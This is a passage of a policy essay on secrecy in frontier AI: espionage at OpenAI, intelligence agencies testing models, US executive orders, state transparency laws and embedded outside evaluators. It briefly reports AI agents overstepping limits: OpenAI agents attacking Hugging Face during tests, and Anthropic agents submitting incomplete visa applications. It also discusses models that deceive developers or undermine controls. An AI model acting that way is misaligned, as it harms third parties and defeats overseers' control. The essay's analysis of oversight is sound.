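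Prosecutors later alleged that he had recorded dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI in September and uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox, Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported. They also said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

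He is not charged with spying. In November the same prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, although they said he had trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January.

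If the main allegation is true, an employee could record a leading AI company's meetings for weeks before anyone noticed. The company might guard its weights perfectly and still lose its methods this way, because researchers have to talk to one another. But nobody has shown that any rival received the recordings.

Known cases are a poor guide to how common theft is, since they include only people careless or unlucky enough to be caught. Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important atomic spies, began work on the British bomb project in 1941, and investigators did not identify him until 1949. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that AI spies will act out of nationalism, a belief that software should be open, or a desire for money. Money is a stronger motive in private companies because the penalties are lower. The OpenAI engineer faces up to five years in prison, while an atomic spy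 could face decades or execution.

Stricter vetting would stop some of them, but it has drawbacks. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Tighter rules can also discourage people from reporting problems. CNA reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information. The researchers replied in a public letter that the abrupt dismissals could make staff less willing to raise safety concerns.

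### Secret at home but known abroad

The worst result would be a project that the public and the legislature know nothing about but rival governments can follow in detail. Few outsiders could catch its mistakes or stop its leaders from abusing their power, and it would lack the long lead that secrecy is supposed to provide in return.

A secret AI project could easily end up hidden from its own country's legislature but not from foreign intelligence, as the Manhattan Project nearly was. A government can use classification rules and an unlisted budget to keep legislators out, but these don't stop spies. Foreign intelligence agencies also have far more money and skill than the journalists and members of Congress who might ask questions at home. Project leaders who fear an investigation may worry more about the people who could shut them down than about spies, as Groves did. If the project is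 leaking, no outside committee is in a position to find out.

Leaders who wrongly believe that their secret is safe may also reject a good agreement. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of preventing an arms race. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea. Telling the Soviets would have given away little, because their spies had already sent home much of what Churchill wanted to protect. Ord is unsure whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War, or whether it seemed sensible given what people knew at the time.

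The 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of what theft does to safety. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4, enmity is 0.8, and spies then halve the lead:

| | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals anything | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| The leader knows about the theft | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| The leader does not know | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |

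In the last row, the leader still takes precautions at a level of 0.5 because it believes its lead is large enough to allow them. The rival is now only 0.2 behind, and if its spies also report the leader's safety level, it can win by setting its own just below 0.3. Winning this way is worth about 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The rival would therefore choose to win, and people who supported secrecy to stop it from getting AI would have helped it to get AI first.

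If the leader discovers the spying, enmity may rise as well. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that the exposure of Nunn May in 1946 may have made countries less likely to agree to international control of nuclear weapons. If enmity in the second row rose from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

Spying could also make a race less intense. The Americans and British feared a German bomb, but they did very little spying on the German programme until late in the war, which Ord finds surprising. A good spy in Berlin might have told them years earlier how far behind the Germans were. Similarly, a government with spies inside a rival's secret AI project might learn that it has less to fear than it thought, while the rival's own citizens still do not know the project exists.

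## What intelligence agencies do in AI development

The 2011 commenters expected that if anyone built advanced AI in secret, it would be an agency such as the NSA. Agencies can also buy AI from companies, test companies' models before release, or protect the companies from foreign spies. An agency that trained its own frontier model would be a secret developer, but one that tests a secretive company's models might be the only outsider able to see what the company has made.

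### Whether agencies build their own

The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were once years ahead of everyone else in cryptography. It was natural to expect them to be ahead in AI too, even though building a frontier model takes far more equipment than making a mathematical discovery.

The best public evidence suggests that American agencies have less capable AI than the public. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, gave military and intelligence agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI, in order to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what their own staff can. He would have had little reason to do this if the agencies already had something better than the models on sale. A small group might have such a model without telling the rest of the government, but then most spies and soldiers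 would not benefit from it.

The memorandum tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI where they can. If security or the nature of the work rules that out, they may develop AI themselves. This permission could cover anything from a small program that recognises ships in satellite pictures to a frontier model, so it is weak evidence that anyone is building a frontier model. There seems to be no public evidence that an American intelligence agency trains its own.

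Such a project would be hard to fund secretly. A one-gigawatt site holds about half a million chips. At an assumed $60,000 per chip, including its share of the building and equipment, the site would cost $30 billion. That is more than a quarter of the roughly $106 billion that the United States disclosed as its intelligence spending for 2024. Even spread over three years, it would take almost a tenth of that budget each year. An agency could instead rent part of a company's data centre, which would be cheaper and easier to hide, but the company would know about it.

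This could change. The memorandum also orders a classified annex and a plan for high-security computing centres to support "next-generation AI systems". Agencies could use these centres to train models or only to run models they have bought, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

### Calls for a state project

Some people want the government to play a much larger part in AI development. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It specifically proposed that Congress fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the Pentagon give the industry priority for supplies. These proposals were more ordinary than the secret government laboratory the name suggests. The companies could go on competing with one another, and Congress would know what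 it was paying for.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something closer to the original Manhattan Project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence or protect it from Chinese spies. He predicted that the leading researchers would move to a secure site. He didn't necessarily expect the government to nationalise the AI companies, and compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with its aircraft manufacturers.

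There are good reasons to think governments will remain customers of AI companies. The companies already have the researchers, the chips and the income from ordinary users, and a government can get the results without managing the research. It can also make suppliers compete for its contracts. It doesn't have to decide early whether to take control, since it could take over a company later if AI became powerful enough to threaten the state.

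A government that cares about secrecy takes a risk by waiting to step in, because foreign spies may already have taken the company's methods by then. A president might also be unwilling to let a private company own something more powerful than the army. Under Aschenbrenner's arrangement, there could be very little difference between the government buying AI and building it. A company whose only important buyer is the government, whose staff all need security clearance and whose results are classified would be a secret state project in practice, even if it still had shareholders.

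The evidence about China is similar, but there is less of it. China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weights model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. Trump's memorandum recommends the same approach to American agencies. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to help with the state's intelligence work, so its agencies may be able to get what they need from companies without training a frontier model.

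There seems to be no public evidence that a Chinese agency trains one either. This is less reassuring than the lack of evidence about American agencies, because China publishes no comparable intelligence budget and its press has much less freedom to investigate. Still, people who want a secret American project to answer a secret Chinese one are guessing that the Chinese one exists. American agencies may know more, and under the memorandum the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them, must make information about foreign AI a priority.

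### Agencies as customers

Intelligence agencies do much of their work on classified networks kept separate from the public internet, so a company that wants to sell them AI has to install it on those networks. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often when given classified material. In spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. At about the same time, Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that OpenAI was offering its most advanced models to vetted users at every level of government.

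Agencies describe what they do with AI only in general terms. The CIA announced in 2023 that it was building a chatbot to help analysts search public information. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to be "much faster" at work that takes analysts days or weeks. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said humans would always "double-, triple-check" the results and make sure they complied with the law. He did not identify the models the agency uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). Claims about particular secret operations are therefore mostly conjecture, although agencies' use of commercial AI is well documented.

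Buying a commercial model does not give an agency a hidden lead in the sense used so far, because others can use much the same model. The agency can still hide how it uses the model, which may matter just as much to the people it watches.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a developer can keep its values when a government wants to use its AI. Anthropic would not let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk when it refused. That spring, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies.

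Anthropic stuck to its values by refusing to drop its limits, even though it lost business and official goodwill as a result. But the Pentagon still had plenty of other AI to choose from, so the refusal may have affected which company supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do.

Suppose each company has a 50% chance of refusing a government's demand. If there is only one supplier, the government has a 50% chance of getting what it wants. With eight suppliers deciding independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, so the government almost certainly gets it. Competition therefore makes a supplier's refusal a weak check on the state, although it also makes it harder for any supplier to take power itself. The companies may not decide independently, since their staff can encourage one another to object. A government that depended on one supplier would also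 have a much stronger reason to force it to obey.

Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position a general policy. Companies must not be able to switch off, degrade or significantly change an AI system that a mission depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. An agency head can make exceptions for up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, identifies this threat to contracts as one of the main things AI companies should know about the memorandum.

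A reasonable argument for the ban on switching AI off is that soldiers could die if a supplier disabled a system during a battle, and that voters did not choose the supplier's managers. But the ban also removes a company's easiest way to enforce its limits. On a classified network, the company may be unable to see what its model is doing, so it has to trust the customer to keep any promises in the contract.

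A company could instead train its limits into the model. The memorandum makes this difficult too. Agencies may customise the models they buy, and the models must be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. An agency that can do this can probably also remove refusals it dislikes.

The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censoring speech or embedding ideological bias. The privacy campaign group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The important difference from Anthropic's position is that government lawyers, whose opinions may be classified, would decide whether a new kind of surveillance was lawful. Anthropic's limit would have applied even if those lawyers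 approved it.

### Testing under the order of 2 June

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order on how the government would test powerful models, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process:

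| Task | Who does it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified tests | The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) | Neither the tests nor the threshold |
| Decide which models are covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | The order requires no announcement |
| Offer a model for testing | The developer, if it wants to | Whatever the developer chooses to reveal |
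| Choose the partners who get early access | The developer and the government together | The order sets no public criteria |

A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing a model.

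The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final figure is closer to 14, but it matters less because taking part is voluntary.

The order does not directly address the hidden lead that people fear from internal deployment. Its 30-day period comes just before a release to partners, but a company may have used the model for its own research long before that. Suppose it does so for the six months before release, its research goes twice as fast as its rivals', and nothing leaks. If the government first sees the model a month before release, the company has already added five months to its lead. The company could request an earlier assessment, because the order also covers models under development, but it doesn't have to. A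 company that never released its best model would never reach the 30-day period.

The tests also cover only hacking. A model below the threshold might still help someone make a biological weapon, or might hide its aims from its developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a general shift from AI safety, in the sense of giving AI human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. It also warns that companies may refuse to take part, the definition may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

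In August, Kosiba said that the NSA wanted "access to all the models", which is more than the order promises, and that it was talking to developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, noted that Kosiba did not name the companies in the testing programme, or confirm that it was fully running or that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. How much the NSA has seen is still unknown. By August, officials had at least finished designing the framework, according to The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models* (2026).

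Earlier that month, ExecutiveGov reported, the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude open-weights models. This exception seems strange, because nobody can withdraw an open-weights release if testers later find a problem. If hacking ability follows the usual lag, an open model will pass the threshold about four months after the first closed model, and the programme will not examine it. The government might still test it after its release, but by then criminals would have it too.

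### The other testers, and a model the government stopped

Some government testing began outside the intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so it can test what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. The new agreements also allow tests in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

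CAISI is therefore better evidence than the NSA programme that the government can find out what secretive companies are doing. But it has fewer staff and much less computing power than those companies, as Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

Trump's order kept testing voluntary, but the same month the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Service suggests that Congress consider how this might affect companies' willingness to comply with the order.

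The restrictions show that the government can stop a company when officials think a model is too dangerous, which a purely voluntary scheme could not do. They may also make companies less willing to show the government their models. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month, and showing it to the government early adds a 10% chance of a three-month suspension. This costs the company an average of 0.1 × 3 × $500 million = $150 million. If the government would probably discover the same abilities after release and suspend the model anyway, showing it early adds much less to the chance of suspension, and the company has less reason to hide it.

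The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the order for a different reason. It argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. Several departments share work on the tests, but the order does seem to leave the final decision about the threshold to the director. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST, the standards institute, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

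These centres, such as Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, depend for money on the government, especially the Pentagon, rather than on AI companies. They might therefore be better at noticing a technical error than at criticising a decision the Pentagon liked. Kantrowitz would probably have wanted people with no access to secret information to do some of the same research.

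### Catching spies, and spying

Protecting a company from spies makes its secrets last longer, so it can reduce openness. Under the June memorandum, the NSA and several departments must form partnerships with willing companies. The agencies may share warnings about foreign spies, help to vet staff, stage practice attacks and make data centres more secure. They are also supposed to help stop rivals from copying models by distillation.

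On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force that includes the FBI and whose aims include stopping foreign states from misusing AI. It will coordinate investigations and recommend which cases prosecutors should prioritise, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The FBI's arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder shows that this work extends to individual companies. These plans are public, but how many spies the agencies catch or miss is conjecture.

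Better security helps a reckless company as much as a careful one that wants to use its lead for safety work. It also gives agencies some influence over whom a company employs. If staff need government vetting to work on the best models, the people most likely to report misconduct may worry about losing their clearance as well as their jobs.

American agencies also spy on other countries' AI. If they found that a feared Chinese project did not exist, the public could not check the finding. Officials who want more money for American AI have a reason to emphasise the most alarming evidence.

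### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean the group has or is trying to build a superintelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reported that the group will not be a research laboratory.

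Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The group is meant to coordinate the government's response rather than act as an ordinary regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. Its charter also calls for a review of how companies report break-ins and other incidents, and how agencies could respond under their existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

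The group began work in mid-October by warning AI companies that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton then called the government "the cop on the beat" and gave the example of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. The group is considering whether to make reports of such incidents mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was concentrating on existing law and that Clayton had received mostly good reviews in Washington.

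On 3 December members of the group met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and set dates for some of their commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Mandatory reports could make companies much less secretive about their mistakes. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach about four weeks after recording it, and a legal deadline might have shortened that delay to days. But a report that goes only to a group led by the intelligence chief might never reach the public.

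Clayton also has two jobs that may conflict. He oversees the agencies that judge how quickly China is advancing, and he leads the effort to keep America ahead of China. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton may be honest about China's progress, but there is no separate office to track it, as Hastings-Woodhouse wanted.

### Less secrecy, or another layer of it

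Intelligence agencies could be a remedy for secret development. A company that hides a model from the public may still have to explain it to experts with security clearance, who know things about foreign hackers that its own staff don't. If the experts find something alarming, they can take it directly to people with the power to act. The restrictions on Anthropic's models suggest that the government is willing to act.

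The opposite view is that agencies add secrets of their own. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and nobody has to announce which models meet it. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were criticising the government's approach as ad hoc. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a company tells the White House about its AGI partly so that a whistleblower will have less effect. A testing programme with no public results could also reduce a whistleblower's effect, even if the company did not intend it to.

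Agencies may also gain from the models they test. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If a new model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency can have it fixed or keep it secret for spying. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, until hackers obtained the tool it used to exploit the flaw and published it in 2017. Others then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding details of frontier models could become targets.

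Under the June order, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the partners who defend banks and hospitals get it. The order also creates a clearinghouse, which involves the NSA, to find flaws and distribute fixes. Those 30 days could therefore help defenders if the NSA passes on what it learns. AI gives the agency a stronger reason to share flaws than it had with Windows. China's models are about seven months behind on average. If China is also that far behind in finding flaws, a flaw the NSA keeps to itself will stay secret from China for only about seven months, while American computers remain exposed to it.

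Nobody has shown that the NSA has spied on anyone with a model it was testing. The order requires appropriate rules on how the government may use the models, but does not set them out. The suspicion rests on the agency's incentives, its past, and the June memorandum, which directs the same agencies to put the most advanced models into use "without delay".

Judging by the public evidence, intelligence agencies make AI development less secret from a few officials, but hardly less secret from anyone else. This helps if the main danger is a company deceiving the government, but much less if it is a small group of company leaders and officials together making a mistake or abusing their power.

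The public already has to rely on official judgements it cannot check. At the December meeting, officials repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA is probably the organisation best able to judge this, but it also has the most to gain if others keep using a code it can break.

If the NSA gets access to every company's models, it will know how far ahead the leader is, which no company knows. It could tell the leader that its nearest rival was five months behind, so that the leader could stop for three months of tests without losing its lead. It could also tell the president which company to take over.

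## Arrangements between full secrecy and full openness

In *Clopen AI*, a post for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) argued that complete secrecy and complete openness both "seem really bad". Like Bostrom, she thought developers should decide separately how open to be about each kind of information.

In her example, a developer could publish the code that defines an AI's objective but hide the code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check whose values the AI served, and nobody could copy the AI.

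Today's models have no such piece of code, because developers shape their behaviour through training. The nearest equivalent is a document describing how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's Constitution. Fist and colleagues want Congress to require transparency about the documents. But these documents describe only what the developer claims to want, and the owner of a secretly loyal model could publish an unobjectionable one.

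The usual proposal now is for developers to keep the weights and the most dangerous methods secret, but disclose what their best systems can do, what they intend to use them for, why they think the systems are safe and what has gone wrong. Kokotajlo's compromise is one version of this. The idea works because a rival gains much less from knowing what a system can do than from knowing how to build it. But as Krakovna noted, outsiders can't easily verify how much a company is sharing.

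### What the laws require

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

| Information | Who gets it | When |
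|---|---|---|
| The developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks | The public | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Summary of a new model's risks | The public | By the time the developer deploys it to outsiders |
| Summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

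If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the public gets no report on a model that stays inside the company, because summaries of internal use are confidential. Even the emergency office learns about risks rather than progress. A company could truthfully report that its internal use was safe without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed. If nothing leaked, its lead would grow by three months between reports.

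The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the AI must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An executive's seizure of power with obedient AI might involve none of these, because a human would be overseeing the AI throughout. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law would reveal little about a secret state project.

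OpenAI might not have had to report either of its two best-known incidents of 2026. The reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, which must involve physical injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach, so only the deception criterion could plausibly have applied. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to California, not Australia.

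California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported Bonta's claim that nobody knew the full extent of the problem because OpenAI had not been transparent. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

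Bonta has an interest in making OpenAI look secretive, but he also enforces the transparency law, and more than ten months after it took effect he was still complaining that he lacked information. The law gives him little to threaten companies with, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than the smallest company subject to the main duties earns in a day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline would speed up reports of incidents that a company has recognised, but it would help less in a case like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was slow to recognise as the work of its own agents.

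Illinois' SB 315 would add outside audits, but it was still waiting for the governor's signature when CIO Dive reported on it. Auditors could discover that a company was ignoring its safety plan. They would be less useful if the plan was easy to comply with, unless they could also criticise the plan itself.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The makers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that much of this information goes to regulators, whereas California requires more of it to be public.

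The European duties apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so they are a weak check on internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both the European and Californian rules, covers the company's released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they might get around oversight.

Anthropic supported the Californian, New York and Illinois bills. But in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in hacking, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency with the power to block unsafe ones. He bases this proposal on the American regulator that inspects aircraft designs before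 they enter service. But an AI model can do more harm before release than an aircraft in a hangar can. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators often used to test only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests can't show whether a company monitors all the copies it uses internally, or what it does when one misbehaves. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

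Anthropic began one such arrangement in October with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

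Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic gives the evidence to independent evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is close to the compromise that Krakovna wanted.

Evaluators could also uncover a hidden lead. METR has already reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used its models and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. With such evidence, an evaluator might be able to tell the public that AI had doubled the speed of a company's research without revealing how.

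Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

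On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal deployment. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

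OpenAI keeps more control over its assessors than Anthropic does over METR. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms from Apollo. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

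Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms do not fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors may still find technical faults, since they can examine models, training data and monitoring records. They are less likely to discover that managers are abusing their power or hiding a problem, because the best witness may be a worried employee, whom managers can keep out of the interviews.

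The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, overlaps with these pledges. It covers internal controls, external auditors and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its four assessments as part of keeping its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Each company's agreement with its auditors largely determines whether the auditors see internal models and what the public hears about those models.

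### Proposals that go further

Companies do not have to disclose most of what outsiders would need to know about automated research. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want companies to publish how well AI does particular research tasks and how much of their own research they have automated. But they recommend legally requiring disclosure only of information about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and intended model behaviour. Under their proposal, a company with a hidden lead would therefore decide for itself whether to publish evidence of that lead.

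Two bills in Congress would require some reports about internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This comes closer to giving warning of a hidden lead, but the word "unprompted" might exempt a company that had told its AI to do research.

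Employees could raise the alarm instead. California's law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. These protections do not cover telling a journalist. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might have to rely on older laws that protect staff who report lawbreaking.

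A joint international project would change who does the work as well as who can see it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secure organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits. Stafford and Trager studied a similar bargain, sharing benefits in return for restraint, but MAGIC's members would own the leading project together.

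Experts from rival countries on a joint project could watch one another, which would make it hard for any government to use the project to gain a secret lead or to make the AI loyal to that government. But they could also leak the project's secrets. If ten governments each had a 10% chance a year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The members would also need inspectors to check that none was running a second project at home.

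### How the arrangements compare

Most of these arrangements are too new to have produced results, so the ratings below are judgements based on their terms.

| Arrangement | Reveals a hidden lead? | Protects dangerous methods? | Effect on a race | Lets outsiders find mistakes? | Limits abuse by the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Hardly | Yes | Small | Partly, mostly after release | Hardly |
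| New York's RAISE Act | Hardly | Yes | Small | Partly, with faster incident reports | Hardly |
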